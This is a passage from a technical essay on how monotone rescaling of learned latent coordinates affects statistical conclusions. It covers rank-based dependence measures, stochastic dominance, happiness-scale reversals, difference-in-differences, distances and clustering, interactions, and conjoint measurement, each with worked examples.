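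Laboratories can make their estimates of dependence identical on all increasing scales by first replacing the values with ranks. Ma and Sun estimate mutual information by converting the data to ranks and applying a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy. Póczos and colleagues instead measure how far the ranked data are from an even spread over the unit square. They point out that without ranking, a program for selecting variables might choose different ones simply because someone recorded a weight on a logarithmic scale.

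Copula densities are hard to estimate from ranks near the edges of the unit square, because the density can be infinite there and ordinary estimates assign probability outside the square. In *fastMI*, Purkayastha and Song (2024) therefore convert ranks to normal scores, estimate the density on that scale and convert it back. The normal scores serve only to make the density easier to estimate, so the method does not require a Gaussian copula. In their simulations, the method was more accurate than the leading alternative and faster on large data sets. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) describes the same conversion as a way to reduce the bias of the nearest-neighbour estimator.

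Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, tested how much changes of variable affect estimates of mutual information. They applied continuous one-to-one maps, which leave mutual information unchanged, to distributions where its value is known. They compared nine estimators on the resulting 40 tasks, with 10,000 observations per task. Most estimates for pairs of single variables were reliable. In higher dimensions, the main estimators got progressively worse as the tails were lengthened by raising values to a power while keeping their sign.

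A spiral map, which rotates points by an angle that grows with their distance from the centre, was harder still. For normal data with three dimensions on each side, neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats, but after the spiral they became inaccurate at 2 nats. The spiral mixes coordinates, so it is not an elementwise reparameterization, and ranking each coordinate cannot undo it. This kind of ambiguity remains when a theorem identifies only a block of coordinates rather than each one separately.

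Czyż and colleagues warn researchers who study learned representations not to assume that an estimate of mutual information is invariant just because mutual information is. Ranking the values makes laboratories' estimates agree for separate coordinates, but the estimate they agree on may still be wrong. No preprocessing method consistently improved accuracy in the benchmark.

Later tests gave similar results. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks to transform normally distributed data into shapes such as moons and circles without changing the mutual information. All the estimators did much worse on the transformed data. No type of estimator was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods did well in low dimensions, while estimators based on generative models handled high mutual information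 better but needed more data.

Some of the difficulty comes from mutual information itself. Suppose 1% of the pictures have a shade that is an exact function of size, and in the rest the two are independent. The mutual information is infinite, although a small sample might contain none of the exceptional pictures. Ding and Li prove that, under conditions they consider realistic, the worst-case error of any estimator of mutual information is infinite. They recommend half the average distance between the copula's density and 1,

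½ ∫∫ |c(u, v) − 1| du dv

which equals 0.01 in this example. It is also invariant under monotone changes of scale, and they show that it can be estimated consistently under the same conditions.

An analyst can test whether size and shade are independent without accurately estimating how strongly they depend on each other. The analyst shuffles the shade values among the pictures many times, recalculates the chosen measure each time, and checks whether the original value is unusually large. Shuffling breaks any link between size and shade without changing either distribution. If the pictures are independent draws, the test controls the rate of false alarms whatever the two distributions are. With a measure based on ranks, the result is also the same under any increasing change of scale.

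### The limit on conditional independence tests

No equally general test exists for conditional independence when the third variable is continuous. If that variable had a few discrete levels, one could shuffle shade among pictures at the same level, but exact matches on a continuous coordinate are rare. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time. This holds for any dependent distribution and any sample size, so the test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

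A continuous variable can contain information too fine for a sample to reveal. For any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, we can alter Z very slightly so that its distant decimal places record the value of X. Anyone who knew Z exactly would then know X almost exactly, and Y could add almost no information about X. The samples would look the same as before, so a test that detected the original dependence would raise a false alarm on the altered distribution.

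Every useful test must therefore exclude some distributions by assumption. One option is to assume a Gaussian copula. Shah and Peters instead assume that flexible regressions can predict X from Z and Y from Z accurately enough, and their test checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. If X and Y are independent given Z, the errors of the best possible predictions are uncorrelated on every scale. In the earlier example, a flexible regression on exp(Z) could fit the logarithm and avoid the false partial correlation of 0.29. However, uncorrelated errors do not rule out other forms of conditional dependence.

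Encoder errors can also make conditionally independent variables appear dependent. If the encoder returns Z plus independent noise with a tenth of Z's variance, the coordinate is no longer an invertible function of Z. In the example with X = Z + e₁ and Y = Z + e₂, the partial correlation given this noisy coordinate is 0.08. With 1,000 pictures, the standard test statistic would be about 2.6, enough to reject conditional independence at the 5% level even though X and Y are independent given Z.

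## Comparing groups and changes over time

Whether Monday's discs are larger than Tuesday's is a question about how size depends on the day, a variable with only two values here. Most analysts would compare averages, but a change of scale can reverse the order of two averages, as the earlier example of five-point ratings showed. Every comparison below assumes that one encoder produced all the values from data with one mixing function, but the order can reverse even then.

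Suppose group P contains three pictures with values 1, 1 and 10, and group Q contains three with values 3, 3 and 3:

| Comparison | Group P | Group Q | Higher group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 4 | 3 | P |
| Mean logarithm | 0.77 | 1.10 | Q |
| Median value | 1 | 3 | Q |
| Median logarithm | 0 | 1.10 | Q |
| Chance that a random member exceeds one of the other group | 1/3 | 2/3 | Q |

P has the higher mean only because of one large value, which the logarithm pulls closer to the rest. The medians and the one-in-three chance depend only on order, so Q is higher by both measures on either scale.

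### When the order of two means is safe

Let F_P(t) be the share of group P with values of at most t, and F_Q(t) the same share for Q. For any smooth increasing scale φ, the mean of φ in P minus its mean in Q is

∫ φ′(t) [F_Q(t) − F_P(t)] dt

This is because φ(z) equals φ's lowest value plus its total rise up to z. The slope at t adds to φ(z) for every picture with a value above t, so it contributes to each group's mean in proportion to the share of the group above t.

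For t between 1 and 3, two thirds of P but none of Q lies at or below t, so Q gains two thirds of the rise in φ over that interval. Between 3 and 10, P gains one third of the rise. On the original scale, φ rises by 2 and then by 7, so Q gains 1.33, P gains 2.33, and P leads by 1. On the logarithmic scale, φ rises by 1.10 and then by 1.20, so Q gains 0.73, P gains 0.40, and Q leads by 0.33.

Group P stochastically dominates group Q if F_P(t) ≤ F_Q(t) for every t. This means that, for every threshold, the share of P above it is at least as large as the share of Q above it. P stochastically dominates Q if and only if the mean of P is at least as high as the mean of Q on every increasing scale, provided the means exist.

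Both directions of the proof follow from the formula. With dominance, the bracket and the slope are never negative, so the integral can't be negative either. Without dominance, the bracket is negative over some range of values, and a scale that is steep there and almost flat everywhere else gives Q the higher mean. So if each group has the larger share above some threshold, either can have the higher mean, depending on the scale. A decreasing scale reverses every comparison, so the orientation has to be fixed first.

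### A procedure for two groups

An analyst with an oriented coordinate can proceed as follows:

1. Plot the cumulative distributions of both groups on the same axes. Any increasing scale will do, because a change of scale stretches the horizontal axis but moves both curves together.
2. If the curves do not cross, report that the group with the lower curve has the higher values. The means will agree on every increasing scale, although the size of their difference will not.
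3. If the curves cross, report the percentile at which they do, and compare the medians or other quantiles. Report the probability of superiority too.

The curves may cross in a sample by chance. With 1,000 pictures in each group, the vertical gap between them has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points near the median, so a reversal of one or two points there is weak evidence of a real crossing. Curves that don't cross in the sample may still cross in the population, especially in the tails, where there are few pictures.

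The probability of superiority is the chance that a random member of one group has a higher value than a random member of the other, with ties counted as half. It depends only on order, and reversing the coordinate changes it from p to 1 − p. If one group dominates the other, its probability of superiority is at least one half.

When two groups' cumulative distribution curves cross, the median and the probability of superiority can disagree. Suppose group A has values 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and group B has values 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10. Group A has the higher median, but the value from A is higher in only 9 of the 25 possible pairs. Both results hold on every increasing scale. They differ because the median comparison uses only the middle values, while the probability of superiority uses every pair.

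The probability of superiority can also fail to rank three groups. Suppose Monday's discs have values 2, 4 and 9, Tuesday's 1, 6 and 8, and Wednesday's 3, 5 and 7. Monday's value is larger than Tuesday's in five of the nine pairs, Tuesday's is larger than Wednesday's in five, and Wednesday's is larger than Monday's in five. Medians always give a consistent ranking, and here they put Tuesday first.

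### Happiness surveys

Economists have argued about this problem in happiness surveys. A typical question offers the answers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Researchers often assume that each answer covers a range of an underlying continuous quantity, that this quantity has a normal distribution in each group, and that everyone uses the same two cutoffs. With the cutoffs set to 0 and 1, the shares of the three answers determine each group's mean and standard deviation.

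Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that the resulting order of the means is safe only if the standard deviations are exactly equal. Two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and unequal standard deviations s₁ and s₂ always cross, at

u = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

so neither dominates the other. The argument does not depend on careless answers. As Bond and Lang (2016) stress in a draft of the paper, it would hold even if surveys measured happiness perfectly, as long as happiness itself is ordinal.

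An exponential scale is enough to reverse the means. If X is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the mean of exp(cX) is exp(cm + c²s²/2), which gives the more variable group an advantage that grows with c. The two groups have equal means at

c = 2(m₁ − m₂) / (s₂² − s₁²)

and the order reverses beyond that point. If the group with the higher mean is also the more variable one, c is negative. The increasing scale is then −exp(cX), which stretches the low end instead of the high end.

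In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) reversed nine well-known findings in this way. To judge how extreme each scale was, they compared the skewness of the resulting happiness distribution with that of American incomes. Five of the comparisons were:

| Finding if happiness is normally distributed | c at which it reverses | Skewness compared with incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Married men are happier than men who never married | 0.32 | Less |
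| Families who left poor areas with a housing voucher are happier than similar families without one | 1.33 | Slightly less |
| People are less satisfied in years when they are disabled | 1.41 | Much more |
| Average happiness in the United States falls as national income rises | −0.68 | Less, and to the left |
| Married women are happier than women who never married | −2.69 | Much more, and to the left |

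The voucher result comes from Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that assigned vouchers at random. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it does not determine the scale on which to average their happiness.

Rankings of countries changed even more. Among 59 countries, Nigeria had the highest mean happiness at c = 1.72 and the lowest at c = −1.72. Some positions were steadier. On all the scales Bond and Lang tried, Uzbekistan ranked between second and eighth, and Iraq stayed in the bottom ten.

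These reversals concern means. In the voucher experiment, the fitted normal distributions have means of 0.60 with a voucher and 0.44 without, and standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.79. A normal distribution's median equals its mean, so the voucher group also has the higher median, and this remains true on every increasing scale. Its probability of superiority is about 56% on all of these scales. Both results still depend on the assumption that some common scale makes the two distributions normal.

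That assumption matters a lot for some of the reversals. For men, the two fitted distributions cross at about the 77th percentile of those who never married, well within the range of ordinary answers. For women, they cross 6.7 standard deviations below the mean of those who never married, where the normal distribution puts fewer than one woman in 100 billion, so no survey could show whether the curves really cross there. With a latent coordinate, the analyst has a value for every picture and can compare the observed distributions directly, without assuming anything about the far tails.

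Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the same cutoffs, wherever a survey offered at least four answers. Again assuming normality, they rejected equal cutoffs in every case. People with disabilities, for example, appeared to have lower standards for reporting high satisfaction. Groups with different cutoffs are like groups encoded with different encoders, and neither medians nor stochastic dominance can correct for the difference.

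### Which distortions are plausible

Many happiness researchers reply that a reversal matters only if the scale that produces it is believable. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, examined changes in the numbers attached to the answers, such as replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 2.5. Such a change can reverse a variable's effect on mean happiness only if the variable moves people up in one part of the distribution and down in another.

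Their main example is the American income finding. As national income rose, answers shifted toward the middle option, "pretty happy". The share of "very happy" answers fell by 0.054 per unit of log income, and the share of "not too happy" answers fell by 0.025. If the answers are equally spaced, mean happiness falls slightly, because the "very happy" share fell more. Mean happiness rises instead if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik accept that such a ratio may be plausible. However, even if the upper step is zero, the rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bond and Lang did obtain a significant rise, but their method assumes a distribution of happiness within each answer, which the survey does not measure.

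Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested the disputed question systematically in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. They first ran an experiment on how people use response scales and found that people depart only mildly from equal spacing. They used the upper end of their estimates as the limit of plausible distortion. They then recalculated the results of 72 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, which contained 3,163 estimates of main interest. About 20% of the results changed sign under some plausible scale, and about 60% did when any increasing scale was allowed.

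About 94% of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level remained significant at the 5% level on every increasing scale. Estimates with original p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were fragile even under plausible scales. Comparisons of effect size were even less reliable, and the effect of unemployment relative to that of income could vary tenfold. In 14 further papers, on subjects such as trust and attitudes to risk, signs reversed about as often as in the wellbeing research.

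Kaiser and Lepinteur's check for sign reversals also works for a latent coordinate, even when the analysis adjusts for other variables. For each threshold k, the analyst records whether each picture's value is at most k, and regresses this yes-or-no variable on the group and the other variables. The group difference in the ordinary regression has the same sign on every increasing scale exactly when the group's coefficient has the same sign at every threshold. Without other variables, the check is whether the two groups' cumulative curves cross.

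Medians would avoid the problem, as Kaiser and Lepinteur acknowledge, but they keep to means because most policy questions concern averages. An analyst who needs a mean can calculate how much the scale must be distorted to reverse a comparison. For groups P and Q, the means are equal when φ is on average 1.75 times as steep between 1 and 3 as between 3 and 10. For the logarithm this ratio is 3.2, which gives Q the higher mean. An analyst with good grounds for believing that the ratio is at most 1.5 could conclude that P has the higher mean.

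Such grounds are harder to find for an encoder than for a survey. Survey researchers can study how people use the answers, but their finding of mild distortion applies to people, whereas an encoder's scale comes from its architecture and training. The slope of laboratory B's logarithm falls tenfold between laboratory A's values of 1 and 10, yet the two models fit the pictures equally well. The 60% figure is therefore more relevant to a coordinate known only up to a monotone map, although the share could be quite different for any particular set of latent comparisons.

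### Gaps that grow or shrink

Even when one group dominates another throughout, the order of their values does not show whether the gap between them is growing. This is a problem for test scores, because a point may represent different amounts of learning at different levels. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, applied order-preserving changes of scale to reading scores from two American studies of children. In one study, the gap between black and white children had appeared to grow from the start of kindergarten to third grade, but plausible changes of scale reversed this trend. In the other study, such changes greatly reduced the growth in the gap.

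A follow-up by Bond and Lang describes the range of results that order alone permits, from a gap that is small in kindergarten and then shrinks to one that is absent at first and then grows. The scores still show which children read better within each test, but they don't show whether schools are widening the gap.

Difference in differences, a standard method for estimating the effect of a policy, compares changes in the same way. It subtracts the change in an untreated control group from the change in a treated group. Suppose the controls move from 1 to 2 while the treated move from 4 to 6:

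| Scale | Change in treated | Change in controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Logarithms | 0.41 | 0.69 | −0.29 |

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without treatment the treated group's average would have changed by as much as the control group's. On the original scale, the treated group would then have moved from 4 to 5, so its actual value of 6 suggests a positive effect. On the logarithmic scale, it would have doubled to 8, so the same 6 suggests a negative effect. The two analyses make different assumptions about what would have happened without treatment, and a coordinate without a fixed scale gives no reason to prefer either.

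For four single values, the sign of the difference between the two groups' changes is sometimes the same on every increasing scale. This happens when one group rises and the other falls, or when both rise and one group's range contains the other's. For example, if the controls move from 2 to 3 and the treated from 1 to 4, the treated rise more on every increasing scale because their range includes the controls' entire rise. If both groups rise and neither range contains the other, as with 1 to 2 and 4 to 6, the sign depends on which increasing scale is used. The same rule applies to four group medians, as long as each is the value of an actual picture, but not to means.

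### Changes-in-changes

Athey and Imbens (2006), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference‐in‐Differences Models*, developed a method called changes-in-changes whose assumptions do not depend on the outcome's scale. It matches values by percentile instead of subtracting them. Consider two groups of discs, with a change to the drawing program that affects only the second group:

| Group | Values before | Values after |
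|---|---|---|
| Controls | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 11 |
| Treated | 3, 4, 10 | 5, 8, 13 |

Ordinary difference in differences gives +1 on the original scale and −0.06 in logarithms. Changes-in-changes takes each pre-treatment value in the treated group and finds its rank among the control values at that time. The value 3 ranks third from the bottom. The third-lowest control value afterwards is 6, so the predicted value without treatment is 6. Similarly, 4 would have become 7, and 10 would have become 11.

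In general, let F_C0 and F_C1 be the cumulative distributions of the controls before and after, and F_T0 that of the treated before. The predicted distribution of the treated without treatment is

F(y) = F_T0(F_C0⁻¹(F_C1(y)))

A laboratory that uses logarithms finds the same positions in the same lists, so it predicts ln 6, ln 7 and ln 11. The prediction is equivariant, and both laboratories can compare it with the observed outcomes. The treated group's median is 8 and the predicted median is 7, so the treatment raised the median on every increasing scale.

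The effect on the mean may still depend on the scale. The lowest treated value is 5, below the predicted 6, and the highest is 13, above the predicted 11. The actual and predicted distributions therefore cross, and a scale that is steep enough between 5 and 6 makes the average effect negative. Changes-in-changes gives a scale-free prediction, but the theorem on comparing two groups still applies when we compare the actual values with that prediction.

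The method also assumes that, without treatment, the relation between the percentiles of the two groups would stay the same over time. If discs of size 3 in the treated group were about to grow faster than discs of size 3 among the controls for a reason other than treatment, the prediction would be wrong on every scale. The method also needs controls with values similar to those in the treated group. In the earlier example, all the controls start at 1 and all the treated at 4, so the controls provide no information about how a disc of size 4 would change without treatment.

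### When parallel trends hold on every scale

Ordinary difference in differences can be valid whatever the scale, under a condition found by Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*. Parallel trends hold on every strictly monotone scale exactly when

F_T1(y) − F_T0(y) = F_C1(y) − F_C0(y) for every y

where F_T1 is the distribution that the treated would have had afterwards without treatment. In words, the share of the group at or below each threshold must change by the same amount in both groups. The reason is again that a mean on any scale is a weighted sum of shares above thresholds. If all the shares change in parallel, so do all the means, and if the shares at some threshold don't, a scale that is steep there will reveal it.

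The condition rules out the simplest example. When the controls move from 1 to 2, the share of them at or below 1.5 falls from 100% to zero. None of the treated start that low, so the condition would require their share to fall from zero to −100%, which is impossible.

Roth and Sant'Anna show that the condition holds in only three situations. In the first, the two groups have the same distribution in each period, as when treatment is randomly assigned. In the second, neither group's distribution would change over time without treatment. In the third, each group is a mixture, in the same proportions, of one part whose distribution is the same in both groups and another part whose distribution doesn't change over time.

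Their example of a mixture is a workforce in which half of each group is young and half is older. Young workers' earnings rise equally in both groups, while older workers' earnings differ between the groups but stay constant over time. Mean earnings rise from 22.65 to 33.12 in the control group and from 51.10 to 61.57 in the treated group, an increase of 10.47 in both. Mean log earnings rise by 0.50 in both. Changes-in-changes would give a wrong prediction here, so neither method is always safer than the other.

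We can test the equation by rearranging it to get the distribution F_T1 and checking whether any share is negative, which is impossible in a real distribution. Roth and Sant'Anna applied this test to wages in American states that raised their minimum wage and states that did not. For 2007 to 2015, the implied share of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour was negative, and they rejected the condition (p < 0.001). For 2010 to 2015, they could not reject it (p = 0.29), but this does not prove that it holds.

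When the condition does hold, Roth and Sant'Anna note that parallel trends hold under every transformation of the outcome, even one that shuffles discrete levels or exchanges separate pieces of the support. Changes-in-changes relies on the order of the values, so it can fail under transformations that change that order. But Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, expect the condition to fail in most settings where researchers use difference-in-differences without random assignment.

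Roth and Sant'Anna warn against relying on parallel trends over several pre-treatment periods to find the right scale. If the outcome can take enough different values, the two groups will have moved in parallel on several scales before the treatment, and their trends can still diverge afterwards on at least one of them.

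## Combining coordinates: sums, distances and interactions

Each coordinate has its own unknown change of scale, so the result of an analysis that combines several coordinates can depend on which scales were used. Suppose a buyer wants discs that are both large and dark, and scores each picture by adding its size and shade coordinates. Picture A has the values (1, 4) and picture B has (3, 3), so B ranks higher, by 6 to 5. If another laboratory's shade coordinate is the square of this one, A scores 1 + 16 = 17 and B scores 3 + 9 = 12, so A ranks higher.

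### Sums and indices

B has the higher value on size and A has the higher value on shade, so either can have the higher sum, depending on the scales. B's sum is higher if the size scale is steep enough between 1 and 3, and A's is higher if the shade scale is steep enough between 3 and 4. The same is true of any two items that each lead on at least one coordinate.

If one item dominates another, meaning that it is at least as high on every coordinate and higher on at least one, it has the larger sum on any choice of increasing scales, because these scales preserve the comparison on each coordinate. The direction of each coordinate has to be fixed first, since reversing one can change whether an item dominates. For example, neither A = (1, 4) nor B = (3, 3) dominates the other, but reversing the shade coordinate gives A = (1, −4) and B = (3, −3), and B then dominates A.

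Weighting the coordinates doesn't settle any more comparisons between sums, because multiplying a coordinate by a positive weight is another change of scale. A dominant item has the larger sum under all positive weights, and the other comparisons remain open. An expert who wants size to count twice as much as shade has to specify the scales on which both are measured. Giving every coordinate a variance of one fixes the units but not the spacing of the values.

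Dominance settles fewer comparisons as the number of coordinates grows. With d independent continuous coordinates, the chance that one of two random items dominates the other is 2^(1−d), which is 1/2 for two coordinates and 1/512 for ten.

If laboratories add percentiles instead of raw values, they all get the same ranking, but a different reference population could reverse that ranking, so such an index is a convention.

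### Distances, clusters and principal components

The usual (Euclidean) distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of their squared coordinate differences. If picture P is at (1, 1), Q at (3, 1) and R at (1, 4), then Q is P's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 2, while R is at a distance of 3. Squaring the first coordinate, size, moves Q to (9, 1), which is 8 from P, so R becomes the nearest.

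Given three pictures P, Q and R, we can be sure that Q is at least as close to P as R is only if Q lies between P and R, or ties with one of them, on every coordinate. Each squared difference from P is then no larger for Q than for R on any monotone scale, even a reversed one. If Q falls outside that range on even one coordinate, a scale that is steep enough between Q and the range makes Q farther from P than R is.

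Syrota and colleagues prove that when a model's latents are known only up to a diffeomorphism of the whole space, Euclidean distances are identifiable, even up to a common factor, only if the surface of images that the decoder can produce has no curvature. They also trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. Euclidean distances varied more between models than distances measured through the decoder, for both handwritten digits and faces.

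Clustering methods that rely on distance have the same weakness. The k-means method divides observations into k groups so that the total squared distance from each observation to its group's mean is as small as possible. With two groups, the three laboratories divide the same five disc pictures in three ways:

| Laboratory | Coordinate | Best two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| A | z | Images 1 to 4; image 5 |
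| B | log z | Images 1 and 2; images 3 to 5 |
| C | −1/z | Image 1; images 2 to 5 |

Rescaling a coordinate can change its clusters, and the only property they always keep is that each is an unbroken run in rank order. Widening the gap between any two neighbouring images can make that the best place to cut.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the coordinates with the largest variance, with the squared weights adding up to one. If size and shade both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the first component weights them equally and accounts for 75% of the total variance. If shade is multiplied by ten, the first component accounts for 99% and gives shade about 20 times the weight of size. Standardizing the coordinates prevents this, but the result still depends on linear correlation, which can change under a nonlinear change of scale. If the two coordinates are jointly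 normal and a laboratory replaces each value x with exp(2x), their correlation falls to 0.12 and the first component's share after standardizing is only 56%.

Converting every coordinate to percentiles or normal scores before computing distances, clusters or components gives the same results under any increasing change of each coordinate's scale. The distances still depend on the reference population, as any difference in percentiles does.

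### Interactions

Suppose the drawing program has two switches, and the size coordinate takes these values:

| | Second switch off | Second switch on |
|---|---|---|
| First switch off | 1 | 2 |
| First switch on | 3 | 6 |

The second switch adds 1 when the first is off and 3 when the first is on. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the other. On a logarithmic scale, the second switch adds 0.69 in both cases, so there is no interaction.

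Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for research on memory. In a hypothetical experiment, people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall falls further in the second condition. This doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there, because the experimenter measures the probability of a correct response, and nobody knows the function that connects it to the information in memory. Loftus drew four possible functions, of which two preserve the interaction, one removes it and one reverses it.

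*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km journey, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while the same increase in speed from 60 to 70 saves only about 14.

An interaction is removable if some increasing map makes the effects equal. In the table above, the lowest and highest values are in opposite corners, and equal effects require

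φ(6) − φ(3) = φ(2) − φ(1)

The intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 6 do not overlap, so an increasing map can stretch one without changing the other. It can make the two steps equal, as the logarithm does, or make the first step larger, which reverses the interaction. The same is possible for every two-by-two table in which the two rows change in the same direction as each other, and so do the two columns.

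In a crossover, the order of two conditions reverses. Suppose the rows are 1, 5 and 3, 2. The second switch raises the coordinate in the first row and lowers it in the second. An increasing map preserves both directions and a decreasing map reverses both, so the second switch's effects in the two rows can never become equal. Sometimes a crossover is visible only in the columns. With rows 1, 4 and 2, 3, both rows rise, but the first column rises while the second falls. This is the earlier case of nested ranges, where the sign of a difference in differences is safe.

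A change of scale can reverse a main effect, the overall effect of one factor, although Loftus assumed that main effects were always safe from this. If one row contains 1 and 5 and another contains 3 and 2, the first has the higher total, 6 against 5, but after taking logarithms the second does, 1.79 against 1.61. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, state the general rule that, of the two main effects and the interaction, the smallest is always uninterpretable.

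To see why, call the four values w < x < y < z. Each effect compares the sum of two cells with the sum of the other two, and there are only three ways to pair them:

- (y + z) − (w + x)
- (x + z) − (w + y)
- (w + z) − (x + y)

The first two comparisons are positive on every increasing scale. The third can have either sign and is always the smallest in size. It is the interaction when the interaction is removable, and one of the main effects when there is a crossover.

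These arguments treat each cell as a single value. If a cell contains many pictures, a crossover in cell means is guaranteed to persist under any change of scale only if one cell stochastically dominates the other in each of the two opposing comparisons. A crossover in medians is guaranteed to persist if each median is the value of an actual picture.

Thirty-three years after Loftus's paper, Wagenmakers and colleagues checked how well psychologists knew about the problem. None of 14 popular undergraduate statistics textbooks mentioned it. They also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, invented results with a conclusion about the underlying mental process. The results included an interaction that a change of scale could remove, and only four people recognized this.

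They then examined all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, which reported 66 significant two-by-two interactions. Four were clear crossovers, 20 were removable, and 42 were borderline, meaning two of the conditions appeared equal. If those two are exactly equal, no increasing map can remove the interaction, but a nonsignificant difference does not establish equality. Two conditions can look equal because a task was so easy or so hard that everyone scored alike. For nearly half of the 66, the articles gave too little information to classify the interaction without judging a plot by eye. The proportions may differ in other journals.

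A better experiment can sometimes avoid the problem. To compare forgetting in older and younger people, Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest first finding how much study each person needs to recall half of a list after an hour. Both groups then start from the same level, so a later difference between them does not depend on the scale in the same way. An analyst of latent coordinates can likewise match pictures on their starting values before comparing how they change.

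Taking the scale from a theory of the underlying process is less conclusive. In one model of quick decisions, the natural scale is the rate at which a person accumulates evidence. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that this rate may itself be a nonlinear function of neurons' firing rates, so effects that are equal on one scale may be unequal on the other.

### Predicting an outcome from coordinates

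Prediction is easier because the outcome is an observed quantity with its own scale, and the coordinates are only inputs. But the form of the model matters. Suppose the five discs sell for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 dollars, the same as their values in laboratory A. A linear regression on A's coordinate fits the prices perfectly, while one on B's logarithms explains 88% of their variance. For a disc of size 20, the regression on A's coordinate predicts a price of $20 and the one on B's predicts about $11.40.

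An additive model with a free function for each coordinate avoids this. It predicts the outcome as

y = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂)

A laboratory that uses φ₁(z₁) and φ₂(z₂) can replace g₁ by g₁∘φ₁⁻¹ and g₂ by g₂∘φ₂⁻¹ and make exactly the same predictions. The class of additive models is therefore closed under elementwise changes of scale, and the best model in it is equally accurate in every laboratory. Once the coordinate has an orientation, a laboratory can safely conclude that price rises with size, but not that it rises ever faster, because the shape of g₁ still depends on the scale.

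The claim that size and shade contribute additively to price is also safe, because price is in dollars and changing the scale of the inputs only relabels the conditions. In the discussion of interactions, the coordinate was the outcome, so changing its scale changed the size of the effects.

Fitting software can make predictions depend on the scale. Many programs penalize functions that bend too much or divide each coordinate's range into equal intervals, and both procedures depend on the spacing of the values. Using percentiles as inputs makes the fitted predictions agree across increasing changes of scale.

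Decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time use only the order of its values. At each step, the program tries every division of the training pictures into low and high values and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. An increasing map leaves the available divisions unchanged, so the tree sorts the training pictures in the same way. Trees built from A's and B's coordinates can still disagree on new pictures if the program puts each threshold halfway between two training values. Between images 4 and 5, A's threshold is at size 7 and B's is at about size 6.3, so a new disc of size 6.5 would fall below A's threshold and above B's. Setting the threshold at an observed value removes the difference.

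Nearest-neighbour predictors depend on the scale because they use distances. A linear regression that penalizes large coefficients also depends on the scale, and even a change in one coordinate's unit can alter its predictions.

### Recovering scales from an ordering of combinations

An observed ordering of combinations can sometimes supply the missing scales. Suppose viewers compare discs and report which one stands out more, a judgment that depends on both size and shade. Their reports give only an order, but in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that such an order can be enough to measure both factors. They called their theory additive conjoint measurement. The economist Gérard Debreu had independently found a version of it in 1960.

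Write (a, x) for a disc of size a and shade x. The aim is to find a function ψ₁ of size and a function ψ₂ of shade such that (a, x) stands out at least as much as (b, y) exactly when

ψ₁(a) + ψ₂(x) ≥ ψ₁(b) + ψ₂(y)

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give conditions that guarantee such functions:

- **Order.** Viewers can compare any two discs, and their judgments are transitive.
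- **Independence.** If one size stands out more than another at one shade, it does so at every shade, and likewise for shades. Plotted as curves, the judgments do not cross.
- **The Thomsen condition.** If (a, z) matches (c, y), and (c, x) matches (b, z), then (a, x) matches (b, y).
- **The Archimedean condition.** A finite number of equal steps can cover any difference.
- **Density.** The levels are fine enough for the necessary matches to exist.

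Double cancellation is a version of the Thomsen condition for inequalities instead of exact matches.

The matches produce the scale. Suppose a pale disc of size 2 stands out as much as a dark disc of size 1, a pale 4 as much as a dark 2, and a pale 8 as much as a dark 4. By the first match, ψ₁(2) − ψ₁(1) equals the difference between dark and pale. The other two matches give the same difference for the steps from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8. Sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8 are therefore equally spaced on the new scale, as they are in laboratory B's logarithms. Two shades closer together would give smaller steps.

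The resulting scales are unique up to a common unit and separate zero points, so any other solution has the form rψ₁ + s₁ and rψ₂ + s₂, with the same positive r in both. A step in size can therefore be compared with a step in shade. But addition is a convention, because, as Luce and Suppes note, exponentiating both functions gives a multiplicative representation of the same order. The scales also depend on the judgments used to construct them, so ordering the discs by price might give different scales.

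Independence alone is not enough. If it were, as Luce and Suppes observe, one could turn any set of curves that do not cross into parallel straight lines by rescaling the axes. Loftus gives an example with three levels of each factor, where the entries are probabilities of a correct response:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

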